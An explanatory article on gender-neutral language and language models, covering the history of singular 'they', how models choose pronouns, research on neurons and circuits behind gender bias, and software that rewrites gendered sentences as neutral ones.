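# Gender-Neutral Language in Machine-Generated Text: Neutrality and Accuracy

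## Gendered and neutral ways to refer to a person

Gender-neutral language is wording that does not state the gender of the people it refers to, such as "police officer" instead of "policeman", or "they" instead of "he". English grammarians were already arguing over the pronouns in the eighteenth century, and feminist writers made gender-neutral language a public issue in the 1970s. The issue now also applies to language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. They write summaries, emails, translations and stories about people, and in English they can seldom write a paragraph about one person without choosing a pronoun.

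Suppose a user asks a model to tidy up a phone message from a clinic, and the model has to fill the blank in "The doctor will call on Friday, when ___ will have the results." The message doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, so "he" or "she" would add a fact that nobody supplied. "They" leaves the gender open, but it also leaves the reason open: the writer may not know the doctor's gender, may think it irrelevant, or may know that this doctor goes by "they". A reader may also briefly take "they" to mean the whole clinic. Repeating "the doctor" states no gender and can't be read as a plural, but it sounds stiff, and a reader may wonder whether it refers to a second doctor. Often the easiest solution is to avoid a second reference to the doctor: "The doctor will call on Friday with the results."

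The person or character that a word or phrase refers to is its referent. When two expressions, such as "the doctor" and "they", have the same referent, linguists call the relation between them coreference.

### Where a sentence carries gender

Pronouns are not the only words that can convey a person's gender. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a study of software that works out which words refer to the same person, Cao and Daumé (2019) object that earlier research had grouped very different things together as "gendered words". "Mother" and "Mrs." have factual gender (Cao and Daumé call it lexical gender), which means that gender is part of the word's meaning. "Librarian" has stereotypical gender, the gender people associate with a word whose meaning does not include one. Many English speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will infer that the cousin is a woman. Some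 words fall between the two categories. "Actress" means a woman, but "actor" means a man in some varieties of English and only suggests one in others.

A pronoun, by contrast, attaches a gender to a particular person, but it is still an unreliable guide to that person's gender. Cao and Daumé point out that some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it.

Grammatical gender is a system in which nouns belong to classes and other words must agree with them. In Spanish, for example, "el doctor" becomes "la doctora" for a woman, and any adjective changes to match. On the usual view, English does not have grammatical gender. *Beyond She and He*, a framework paper on gender-neutral pronouns, groups English with Swedish and Dutch as "conceptual gender languages", in which a pronoun's gender does not require other words to agree with it. As a result, a writer can often make an English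 sentence neutral by changing one or two words, but may have to change most of the words in a Spanish one.

Both kinds of language have had a masculine generic, a masculine form that speakers use for people in general, for a mixed group or for someone of unknown gender. In Spanish, a group of female students is "compañeras", but the standard word becomes "compañeros" when one male student joins. The English masculine generic is "he", used for anyone. Ann Fisher recommended it in a mid-eighteenth-century grammar, and in 1850 the British Parliament passed a law that masculine words in its statutes should also cover women. In 1979, Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style*, a popular American writing manual, still said that "he" in such sentences had lost all suggestion of maleness. The next edition, in 2000, no longer recommended the usage.

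### Singular "they" since the fourteenth century

Singular "they" refers to one person whose gender is unknown, irrelevant or non-binary (neither exclusively male nor exclusively female). The word came into English from Old Norse as a plural. Accounts of its first singular use differ by some decades, partly because they count different things. Tales of Times Forgotten's *Why Singular 'They' Should Be Grammatically Acceptable* (2021), a blog essay that follows the citations in the Oxford English Dictionary, starts with *Cursor Mundi*, a poem from before 1325, in which "their" refers back to "either". Because "either" here refers to the sun and the moon, the line is weak evidence about people. *William of Palerne*, a romance written between 1350 and 1375, provides better evidence. In it, "each wight" (each person) hurries through the woods until "they" come near the hidden lovers.

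The pronoun refers to no particular person in either poem, and for centuries that was the rule. In Shakespeare's *The Comedy of Errors*, a character says there is "not a man I meet" who does not greet him like "their well-acquainted friend". The word "man" makes the gender clear, but "their" fits because the speaker has no single man in mind.

Writers also used singular "they" to conceal a person's gender. The linguist Dennis Baron, on his blog The Web of Language, describes a newspaper exchange of 1794 in which three women answered a complaint about their singular "they" by writing "we wished to conceal the gender", and invited their critic to invent something better. Many people have tried to invent such a pronoun. Baron lists "E" (in print by 1878), "thon" (1884) and "heer" (1912). At least four people later invented "E" again, apparently without knowing of the first inventor. Newer pronouns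 of this kind include "xe" and "ze", which some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". These invented pronouns are called neopronouns.

The long-standing objection to singular "they" was that a plural pronoun cannot refer to one person. Merriam-Webster's *Singular 'They'* replies that "you" was also once only plural, and nobody now complains about its singular use. Merriam-Webster's *A Note on the Nonbinary 'They'* explains that "they" takes a plural verb even when it refers to one named person. A writer who replaces "he" with "they" must therefore also change "is" to "are".

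The use of "they" for a specific, known person is new, as in "This is my friend, Jay. I met them at work." The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the non-binary use is a tweet from 2009, and Merriam-Webster added the sense in September 2019. *The Chicago Manual of Style* advised against "they" for a person of unspecified gender in formal writing in 2017, but endorsed it in 2024. Ye and Arnold (2026), in *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure*, call the new use "personal they" and the old one "underspecified singular they". They also caution that people who go by "they" are often, but not always, non-binary.

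Speakers treat singular "they" differently depending on whether it refers to a specific person. The linguist Kirby Conrod noticed that professors who would say "someone forgot their backpack" kept calling Conrod "he" or "she". Conrod's *Is Singular They Old or New?* describes a follow-up online survey in which more than 700 people rated how natural sentences sounded. Older people gave lower ratings than younger people only when "they" referred to a specific person. *Abolishing Gender on D* (Conrod 2022) offers a syntactic explanation, proposing that speakers who reject "Taylor is writing their own autobiography" do so because of gender, not number. In their grammar, a pronoun that refers to a specific individual must carry a gender, and "they" carries none. A pronoun that refers to nobody in particular has no such requirement, which would explain why "a woman can feed a baby with their body"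 occurs in ordinary English.

### Four situations

Whether a gendered word is right, wrong or merely a choice depends on what there is to be right about.

| The referent's gender is… | Example | What a gendered word does |
|---|---|---|
| known | A note reads "Dr. Cole finished her rounds" | repeats a fact or contradicts it |
| unknown | "The doctor will call on Friday" | guesses at a fact |
| that of a type of person, not an individual | "A good doctor listens to their patients" | narrows a general statement to men or to women |
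| invented | "Write a story about a doctor" | creates the fact |

"Known" here means known to the writer. The patient who took the clinic's call may know that the doctor is a woman, but a model that has only the message lacks that information. Names are an intermediate case. "Leslie" is weak evidence of a person's gender and "Emma" is strong evidence, but neither name states it. Some studies nevertheless count names as factual gender.

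A model can make the doctor in its story a woman, a man or neither without contradicting any fact about the world. But once the story has called the doctor "she", calling the same doctor "he" later is a mistake. When a text refers to a type of person rather than an individual, the number of readers a gendered pronoun excludes can depend on the subject. "His options" excludes far fewer readers in a leaflet for prostate cancer patients than in a leaflet about the flu.

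### Gendering, misgendering and neutralization

Gendering means assigning a person a gender that the source or prompt does not state. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 640 short English texts in April 2025. One text was about a social worker and gave no clue to their gender. When instructed to make the text funnier, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash called the social worker "the nice lady".

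Misgendering means referring to someone by a gender that conflicts with the one stated or known for them. Conrod's professors misgendered Conrod, who goes by "they", whenever they referred to Conrod as "he" or "she". In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) grade summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o for two separate errors. Each summary gets one yes-or-no mark for a "gender mistake", such as using male pronouns for someone the context specifies as female or non-binary, and another for a "gender assumption", which means assigning a gender when the context mentioned none.

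Gendering and misgendering are harder to tell apart in practice. One of the ProText messages refers to a Mrs. Thompson as "they" throughout, and GPT-4o's version uses "she". Kotek and colleagues describe this as misgendering, which is correct if "they" is Mrs. Thompson's pronoun. If the sender was only being casual, the model added a gender, which is gendering. If "Mrs." already marks her as a woman, as it would under Cao and Daumé's scheme, the model arguably added nothing. The message doesn't contain enough information to show which reading is right, so an error rate based on such cases depends on how the researchers decided beforehand to classify them.

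Neutralization replaces a gendered word with one that states no gender. In a ProText message about a hairdresser, Gemini rewrote "he's going to be signing off on some financial changes" as "they are poised to approve" the changes. Nothing in the new sentence is false, but a reader can no longer tell that the hairdresser is a man. Kotek and colleagues allow such changes under their scoring rules, but they caution that a neutral pronoun may count as misgendering when someone has explicitly asked for a gendered one, and they describe this as a known slight against transgender and non-binary people. A trans woman who has asked for "she" and gets "they" has reason to think that the writer is avoiding "she".

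### Accurate about what, neutral over what

People who call a pronoun accurate may mean any of three things. It may match the actual person's gender, or it may give the same gender information as the source text. They may also mean that pronouns across a large body of text reflect a population, so that, for example, the doctors in the text are men and women in about the same proportions as real doctors.

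A pronoun that matches the source is usually also correct for the person, but not when the source is out of date or mistaken. For example, an old reference letter may call an applicant "she" when he has since transitioned and goes by "he". A summary that repeats "she" would match the letter but misgender him. Cao and Daumé raise a related case, in which software that extracts work histories from résumés could miss the earlier jobs of a candidate who has changed his pronouns.

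Guessing each person's gender correctly as often as possible can conflict with matching the proportions in a population. Suppose 70 of every 100 surgeons in a country are men and 30 are women, and a model must refer to individual surgeons knowing nothing else about them. If it always writes "he", it is right 70% of the time, and no other way of guessing does better. But "he" is then its default gender, the one it uses when the context doesn't settle the question, and all the surgeons in its output are men. If it instead writes "he" at random in 70% of cases and "she" in the rest, its output matches the population, but its chance of being right about any given surgeon falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Always writing "they" avoids wrong guesses but gives the reader no information about the surgeon's gender or the proportions in the profession. For an invented surgeon in a story with no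 source, the only available standard is matching a population, and someone still has to choose which one, such as surgeons today or surgeons in the city and decade of the story.

"Neutral" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the wording of a single text states no gender, or that representation is balanced over many texts. If a model writes a hundred stories about surgeons and uses "they" in all of them, the wording is neutral, but none of the surgeons is recognizably a woman. If it uses "he" in fifty stories and "she" in the other fifty, the set is balanced between men and women but has no non-binary surgeons. No single story in that set is neutral, and someone who reads only one cannot see the balance.

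Neutral wording can even add to gender bias when models use it selectively. In the ProText rewrites, Kotek and colleagues saw neutralization only where the original gender went against the stereotype or where the occupation had no strong stereotype. They saw this in a small number of texts, so the models may not do it generally. If they did, male hairdressers would gradually become "they" while female hairdressers stayed "she", though each rewritten sentence would seem neutral on its own.

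## How a language model chooses between "he", "she" and "they"

A language model scores every word that could come next, and its choice of pronoun depends on those scores. A model that refers to a male hairdresser as "they" contains no written rule about hairdressers or pronouns.

### From context to scores

Suppose a model is writing the clinic's message again, this time about a nurse, and has reached "The nurse will call on Friday, when". It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and neurons, small units that respond to a pattern in a list by adding something to it. By the last layer, the list for "when" also carries information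 from "nurse". The model compares that list with every token in its vocabulary and gives better matches higher scores.

Some of that information may be about this particular nurse. If an earlier sentence is "Nurse Cole finished her rounds", the word "her" raises the score of "she". The rest comes from the text developers used to train the model. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it processes text, to make the model better at predicting the next word in existing documents. If nurses are usually "she" in those documents, the word "nurse" alone will raise the score of "she".

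Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, measured the two influences separately. They gave Meta's Llama models prompts such as "The X laughed because", with a different noun each time in place of X. Each noun had two ratings between −1 (female) and 1 (male), one for the gender in its meaning and one for its stereotype. For Llama 3 8B, the equation that best fitted the results was:

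P("he") − P("she") = 0.333 × factual rating + 0.262 × stereotype rating + 0.082

According to this equation, a noun with no factual gender and the strongest possible female stereotype makes "she" 18 percentage points more probable than "he". The strongest possible male stereotype makes "he" 34 points more probable than "she". The two figures differ because the last term adds the same lean towards "he" for every noun.

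Words that have nothing to do with the person can also affect the model's choice. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, put different dates into the same sentences, which didn't indicate the person's gender. Most of the models they tested, all of an older type that fills in blanks, favored one gender more strongly when the date was earlier.

### From scores to a word

Suppose the model's scores are 2 for "he", 3 for "she" and 1 for "they", and ignore every other word. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The three results are 7.39, 20.09 and 2.72, which add up to 30.19, so the probability of "she" is 20.09 / 30.19, or about 67%. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so a one-point lead always makes a word about 2.7 times as probable as another.

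The software that runs the model then either takes the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. To adjust the random draw, it divides every score by a setting called temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between the scores, which makes the most probable word even more likely.

| Pronoun | Score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | If the software always takes the top word |
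|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 2 | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| she | 3 | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| they | 1 | 9% | 2% | 0% |

Always choosing the most probable word would make every nurse "she", even though the model gave "she" only a two-thirds chance. Always guessing "he" for surgeons similarly makes every surgeon a man.

Once the model chooses a pronoun, that choice influences the words that follow. A "she" that had only a 67% chance of being chosen can make "her" almost certain a few words later. A reader of the finished message can't see that the first pronoun could easily have been different.

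A real model scores its whole vocabulary, so words other than "he", "she" and "they" also get some of the probability. After "when", the next word might be "the", as in "when the results are ready", which avoids the pronoun.

### What training on preferred answers can change

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text. They may train it on example answers, or on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. This adjusts the same parameters as the earlier training, so it can change the score of any pronoun in any context.

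Suppose the people who compare answers prefer "they" for a nurse of unknown gender, and the training raises the score of "they" from 1 to 4 without changing the scores of "she" and "he". "They" now has a 67% chance, "she" 24% and "he" 9%. The model has become much more neutral, but "she" is still 2.7 times as probable as "he". If a user then asks for a version without "they", the model will stereotype nurses as women as strongly as it did before the training.

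If the training comparisons include only people of unknown gender, the model might use "they" more often for everyone, including a nurse whom the prompt calls "she". To teach the model the difference, developers would need to include cases where the gendered pronoun is the better answer.

There is little evidence about what this training does to pronouns. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested ALMA-R, a translation model made by training a version of Llama 2 on preferred translations. When it translated occupations into German, its accuracy score was 30.5 points higher for people whose gender fitted the stereotype than for people whose gender went against it. Training on preferred translations therefore doesn't always remove stereotypes. But the researchers did not test the model before that training, so the gap may have grown or shrunk.

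Training a model on example conversations may reduce its preference for male sentences. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, January 2025) used pairs of sentences such as "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman". In the pairs about professions, the male sentence was more predictable 80.3% of the time for Llama-7B and 73.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B, a chat model that its developers made by training Llama on conversations. A model with no preference would score 50%.

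### Finding the parts that produce gendered words

Researchers can find out which parts of a network lead it to write "she" by changing a part and checking whether the pronoun changes. They can switch off a neuron by setting its value to zero. They can also run two prompts that differ only in the gender of the person described, and copy some of the internal numbers from one run into the other. A third technique leaves the network unchanged and compares what a neuron adds to the model's internal numbers with the model's vocabulary, which shows which words' scores the neuron raises or lowers.

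Yu and Ananiadou used this third technique to trace how Llama-7B continues "The nurse is a". "Woman" was the 15th most probable next word, and "man" was 109th. One neuron in layer 18 makes words such as "himself" and "gentleman" more probable when its value is positive, and words such as "herself" and "actress" more probable when its value is negative. Its value was 0.38 for "The guard is a" and −0.41 for "The nurse is a". The neuron contributes to both stereotypes, so switching it off would affect both.

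Some of the neurons that contributed to "woman" had no special connection with gender. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off two such neurons in layer 2, the model's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic. They then developed a way to filter out these neurons and switched off 50 of the others. This did not affect reading or arithmetic, and it modestly improved the results of two tests of gender bias. They did not check whether the model still connected "sister" with "she".

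In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) reversed a model's pronouns by altering only a few internal directions. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", where the next word should be "he". A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that an attention head can add to the list of numbers that represents a word. Each direction raises the scores of a particular set of words, and the prompt affects only how strongly the head adds it. One direction raises the scores of "her", "she" and "herself", and its average strength was 0.65 in prompts about women and −0.27 in prompts about men. Another raises the scores of "his", "he" and "himself".

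The researchers replaced the strength of each gender-related direction with its average across prompts about the other gender. They also tried multiplying the effect.

| Strength of the change | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| the swap alone | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| fivefold | 100% | 100% |

Before the swap, "he" led "she" by an average of 2.53 points in the prompts about men, which would make it about 13 times as probable. After the swap, "she" led by 1.10 points. In the prompts about women, the swap only reduced the lead of "she" from 2.84 points to 1.01. Other parts of GPT-2 Small therefore seem to make "she" more likely as well. Reversing the preference in both sets of prompts required amplifying the swap. In the prompts about men, the fivefold version gave "she" a lead of 11.8 points, or odds of more than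 100,000 to one. The directions can control the pronoun, but the unaltered model relies on them far less than the amplified version does.

Ahmad and colleagues also found three directions that raise "they" and "their", but did not try to turn a "he" into a "they". Their prompts used names like David and Mary, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same directions also carry stereotypes about nurses and guards.

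### GKnow: facts and stereotypes in the same circuits

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, May 2026) examines whether a model uses the same parts to get from "sister" to "she" as it does to get from "nurse" to "she". The pronoun follows from the meaning of the word only in the case of "sister".

GKnow is a collection of 91,490 English prompts, of which the experiments used 6,992. Each prompt pairs a clue with an expected answer from a different category. The categories are pronouns, explicit gender words such as "woman", names, nouns with factual gender and terms with stereotypical gender. Veloso and Schütze class a prompt as stereotypical if either its clue or its answer is a stereotype, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't [she]" and "She is a [nurse]". They class "The sister is nice, isn't [she]" as factual. They also class "Mary is nice, isn't [she]" as factual, although they acknowledge that inferring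 gender from a name can be wrong. The stereotyped terms include 40 occupations and a list of adjectives such as "nurturing" and "assertive".

Even before the researchers altered Llama-3.1-8B, its response to these clues was very uneven. It gave "she" an average probability of 78.5% after a woman's name and 54.5% after a noun like "sister", but only 14.6% after a stereotypically feminine term, whereas "he" averaged 55.1% after a stereotypically masculine term. This imbalance is consistent with the general lean towards "he" that Limisiewicz and colleagues measured in the earlier Llama 3 8B.

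Veloso and Schütze then looked for circuits, which are sets of connections inside the network that can perform a task almost as well as the whole network. They estimated how much each connection contributed by comparing prompts with versions that had the gender swapped. For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

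The circuits for facts and stereotypes overlapped heavily, and each could often perform the other's task. For example, a circuit found using prompts like "The gender of the nurturing person is?", where the only clue is a stereotype, performed as well as the whole model on prompts where the clue was a pronoun. Circuits for nouns like "sister" also did well on stereotype prompts.

Choosing a pronoun from a fact and choosing one from a stereotype inevitably overlap, because both tasks end with the same word. A model has to raise the score of "she" whether the clue was "sister" or "nurse", and it may well use the same connections to do it. A shared circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model confuses facts with stereotypes, but it does suggest that damaging the circuit to remove the model's use of one will also damage its use of the other.

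Veloso and Schütze tested this by switching off neurons. They identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to gender answers based on stereotypes, and set them to zero. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | the stereotyped one | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| | the opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| | neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Factual | the correct one | 91.5% | 79.9% |
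| | the opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| | neutral | 1.3% | 7.8% |

The percentages are shares among three candidate answers, such as "she", "he" and "they". The raw probabilities are much lower, because the model also gives some probability to the rest of its vocabulary.

In the stereotypical prompts, the neutral answer gained more probability than the stereotyped one lost, and the opposite gender also became less probable. So the model became more likely to refer to a nurse as "they", but not as "he".

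In the factual prompts, the correct answer lost 11.6 points. About 5 of those points went to the opposite gender, which is wrong. The wrong gender became the most probable of the three answers in 5.5% of these prompts, up from none before. Shifts toward "they" are different, since calling a sister "they" hides her gender without misstating it.

A bias test made up of sentences about nurses and guards would not show that the model now makes more mistakes about sisters. In the stereotypical prompts, the share in which the stereotyped answer came first fell from 79% to 53%. Some widely used tests treat 50% as ideal, including StereoSet, which gives its best bias score to a model that prefers the stereotyped sentence exactly half the time. By that standard, the change looks like a clear success.

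Two control experiments support the conclusion that the neurons with a real effect on stereotypes are ones the model also uses for facts. Switching off 50 random neurons changed almost nothing. Veloso and Schütze also switched off neurons that ranked highly for stereotypes but not for facts, which moved the shares by about 0.3 points at most.

But the amount of damage depends on the method and the model. When the researchers set the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to their average values instead of zero, the stereotyped answer fell only to 61.5% and the correct one to 88.2%. In Olmo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the same procedure lowered the correct answer from 90.1% to 57.5%, a larger drop than for the stereotyped answer, which fell from 63.7% to 49.8%.

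### Removing stereotypes and keeping facts

Zakizadeh and colleagues had already measured this problem before GKnow. Their 2023 test, DiFair, has 2,506 sentences with a blank in each. In 1,522 of them, nothing indicates the gender of the missing word, and a model gets a high neutrality score if it gives masculine and feminine words about equal probability. In the other 984, the context settles the gender, and a model gets a high factual score if it strongly favors one gender. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low unless both are high.

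Most of the tested methods for reducing bias raised neutrality but lowered factual accuracy. One method, further training on text with gendered words swapped, raised the neutrality score of BERT-base, a 2018 Google model, from 63.9 to 86.4 but lowered its factual score from 58.0 to 34.1. A few combinations of model and method did better. For example, randomly disabling parts of the network during training made RoBERTa-base more neutral and lowered its factual score by less than a point.

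DiFair's factual score measures how strongly a model favors one gender but not whether that gender is correct, so a model that confidently called a sister "he" would score well. GKnow avoids this problem by specifying the correct answer.

Limisiewicz and colleagues designed a method called dual debiasing to remove stereotypes without this side effect. They ran prompts containing 219 stereotyped occupations and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" through a model. They then looked for directions in the model's layers that correlated with the stereotypes and others that correlated with factual gender. The method erases the stereotype directions but spares those that mainly encode factual gender.

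The researchers proved that this would leave factual gender untouched if the factual and stereotype signals use entirely separate directions and are statistically independent once the model's internal state is known. They call the independence condition strong and unlikely to hold in a real model. In Llama 2 13B, they found that factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread thinly over hundreds. When they spared 12 to 22 directions in each layer, the method removed about 99% of the stereotype signal, but also between 54% and 69% of the factual one.

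The effect on pronouns was smaller. In the equation for Llama 3 8B, dual debiasing reduced the influence of stereotypes from 0.262 to 0.140 and the influence of factual gender from 0.333 to 0.209. A simpler version that does not protect factual gender reduced them to 0.084 and 0.157. Dual debiasing therefore preserves more of both influences. It is a better compromise than the simpler version if facts matter more to the user, but it still removes more than a third of the factual influence.

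Limisiewicz and colleagues scored only the balance between "he" and "she". *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) added neutral wording as a third category. The researchers ran feminine, masculine and neutral sentences through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B and picked out neurons that responded mainly to one of the three forms. They then switched off the neurons for two forms and asked each model to rewrite sentences in the third.

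The changes were small, and for neutral text they were inconsistent. The researchers measured words of the requested kind as a share of all words in the output, and compared this with rewrites by the unaltered model. When they asked for feminine or masculine text, the share rose in every test, but by at most 0.89 percentage points. When they asked for neutral text, the share on the larger of their two sets of sentences rose by 0.22 points in Qwen and fell by 0.31 points in Llama. On the smaller set, it hardly changed in either model. The word lists are rather crude. "Student" and "manager" count as neutral even when "she" appears later in the sentence, and "actor" always counts as masculine.

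Human readers noticed more of a difference. Two annotators judged 200 rewrites from each condition, covering all three forms. They judged that the unaltered models had achieved the requested form in 85% and 87% of cases, and the altered models in 99% and 94%. One annotator thought the altered models always preserved the main idea, while the other thought they did so in only 86% of cases, down from 93% for the unaltered models.

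You and colleagues did not test factual gender separately, so their results can't show whether the method avoids the damage that Veloso and Schütze found. Their task also makes such damage hard to see, because changing "sister" to "sibling" is correct when a user asks for a neutral rewrite but loses information in an ordinary summary. A fair test would switch off the same neurons and then ask for text that should keep the word "sister".

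These studies also disagree about which layers of a model handle gender. A study by You and colleagues found gender-related neurons mostly in the earliest layers. Yu and Ananiadou found important ones between layers 11 and 20, and Limisiewicz and colleagues got their best results by editing layers about two-thirds of the way up. The methods may be detecting different stages of the process, since You and colleagues selected neurons that respond when the model reads gendered words, whereas Yu and Ananiadou selected neurons that affect what it writes.

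### From small models to large ones

The largest model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and most have 7 or 8 billion. Testing a model with 70 billion would have taken more computer memory than You and colleagues had. Ahmad and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method would work on larger models or on models trained to follow instructions.

The arithmetic of scores, probabilities and temperature is the same for language models of any size, but the specific percentages probably vary, since even models of similar size differ. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the gender circuits ran mainly through attention heads, while in Olmo-7B they ran mainly through the layers of neurons.

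Comparisons within model families provide some evidence about the effect of size, but only for relatively small models. In DiFair, BERT-large had a higher factual score than BERT-base (64.8 against 58.0) but a lower neutrality score (58.7 against 63.9). Limisiewicz and colleagues found that stereotypes influenced Llama 2 about equally at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Neither result suggests that stereotypes have less influence as models grow. A much larger model could have more room to store facts and stereotypes separately, but it would still learn from text in which the two usually agree.

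Outside researchers can't repeat the neuron experiments on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the parameters. They can still give such a model pairs of prompts, one about a sister and one about a nurse, and count the errors for each kind. This would show whether a new version had become more neutral by losing facts, though not which parts of the network were responsible. Many recent models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and this text can influence the pronoun, but none of these experiments tested that effect.

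## How software rewrites gendered sentences as neutral ones

A developer who wants neutral text can run a second program over the finished sentences without changing the language model. The simplest program replaces every "he" and "she" with "they", which produces errors such as "they works". It also cannot handle "her", which should become "their" in "This is her pen" but "them" in "This pen belongs to her". *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) and *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) describe programs that deal with both problems.

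### Rules for nouns, verbs and pronouns

Sun and colleagues' algorithm first replaces words that have only one neutral counterpart. "He" and "she" always become "they", and a short list gives replacements for nouns such as "fireman", which becomes "firefighter".

Next the software corrects the verbs. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, finds every verb whose subject was "he" or "she", and a set of rules makes those verbs plural. In "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "grows" becomes "grow", but "is" stays the same because its subject is "dream".

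The last step chooses a replacement for each word that has more than one neutral counterpart. "Her" can become "their" or "them", "his" can become "their" or "theirs", and "he's" can become "they're" or "they've". The algorithm writes out every version of the sentence and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity according to the language model GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower number means a more predictable sentence. If GPT-2 gave every word in a sentence a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

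These are the decisions for "She told her manager that the report was hers":

| Word | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She | always becomes "they" | They |
| told | its subject is now "they", but the past tense has the same form | told |
| her | "their manager" is far more predictable than "them manager" | their |
| was | its subject is "the report" | was |
| hers | has only one neutral counterpart | theirs |

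The result is "They told their manager that the report was theirs." The parser would matter more in the present tense, where "tells" has to become "tell" while "is" stays the same. Parsers make mistakes, and one led the algorithm to turn "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark".

The NeuTral Rewriter produces the same sentence about the report through different steps. Its parser identifies the "her" before "manager" as a possessive, so the program changes it to "their". A grammar checker, LanguageTool, then corrects any verb that doesn't agree with "they", though this sentence has none. In other sentences, the checker also made corrections unrelated to gender, such as changing "cause" to "because". The program also turned "He's worked" into "They are worked" instead of "They have worked".

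Rules this short are possible because few English words state a person's gender. For French, *GeNRe* (2025) relies on collective nouns instead.

### Training a rewriter on the output of rules

Both teams then trained a neural network to do the whole job in one step. The network learns from pairs of sentences, one gendered and one neutral. Few such pairs exist, but gendered sentences are plentiful and the rules can produce neutral versions of them. Sun and colleagues took 100 million sentences from Wikipedia, kept the 15 million that contained masculine or feminine pronouns but not both, and ran the algorithm on these to make the pairs. They also added sentences with nothing to change, which made up 30% of the training pairs, to teach the network to leave such text alone. Vanmassenhove and colleagues made about 2.26 million pairs from Reddit comments.

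A network can outperform the rules that produced its training data. The parser's mistakes are scattered, so for every sentence in which the rules fail to change "dances" to "dance", there are probably many similar ones in which they get the verb right, and the network learns the more common pattern. The network that Sun and colleagues trained correctly wrote "dance", but it also made a new kind of mistake, such as "cost them theirjob". Nearly half of its errors involved spaces, emojis and other rare symbols.

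Both teams measured their programs by word error rate, which is the smallest number of word replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into a reference version, divided by the number of words in the reference. The neutral sentence about the manager has nine words, and the original differs from it in three, so the original has a word error rate of 33%. A program that wrote "them manager" but got everything else right would score 11%.

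| Test sentences | Left unchanged | Rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: 500 from social media, news, films and jokes | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: 3,167 constructed sentences | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| The same team: 500 from subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| The same team: 500 from Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

The error rates look low partly because most words need no change. In the first set, unchanged text has an error rate of 12.40%, so a rate of 0.63% means roughly one error for every 20 changes needed. A single wrong word also makes a whole sentence wrong. In *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) ran the rules from *They, Them, Theirs* on English translations from four languages. The word error rate was never above 0.65%, but about 4% to 6% of the sentences differed from the reference.

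The near-perfect scores of the NeuTral Rewriter's network are less certain. Vanmassenhove and colleagues could not obtain the other team's test sentences, so they could not compare the two projects directly. Rarrick and colleagues later tried the network and could not reproduce its published results.

Sun and colleagues also found that both their systems made more mistakes in sentences about women. GPT-2 sometimes chose wrongly between "their" and "them" when replacing "her", and about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine.

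### What a low error rate can hide

In these tests, the correct rewrite of a gendered sentence is always neutral. A rewriter therefore gets full marks for "they" even when the person described has asked for "she". Sun and colleagues do not recommend "they" over other pronouns, and they say that software should not infer pronouns it hasn't been given. But their program has no information about whose pronouns it is replacing. The NeuTral Rewriter can't change one person's pronouns and leave another's alone. Vanmassenhove and colleagues list that ability as future work.

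Sentences about several people can be ambiguous, so Sun and colleagues excluded them and warn against using their network on text that has not been screened this way. However, they screened the Wikipedia sentences loosely, removing only those that mixed masculine and feminine pronouns. "She told her manager that the report was hers" would have passed, although it is about two people.

Suppose the input is "Maria told the engineers she had failed." The rules produce "Maria told the engineers they had failed." In the original, "she" is singular, so readers take it to mean Maria. In the new version, "they" could mean Maria, the engineers or all of them, and many readers will probably pick the engineers. The program followed its rules exactly, so its word error rate for this sentence is 0%.

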